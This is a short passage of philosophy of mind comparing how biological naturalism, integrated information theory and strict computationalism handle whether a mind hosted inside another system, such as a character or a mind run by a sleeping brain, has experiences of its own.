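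The theories differ in whether they can reject the weak conclusion. A biological naturalist can require that a subject have a living body of its own, and a supporter of integrated information theory can say that a character has no experiences of its own because it is part of a host with more integrated information. These restrictions need defending, but they are consistent with the theories. A strict computationalist can't adopt either. If a much larger brain ran a complete human mind while it slept, the strict computationalist would have to accept that both the sleeper and that mind were having experiences.
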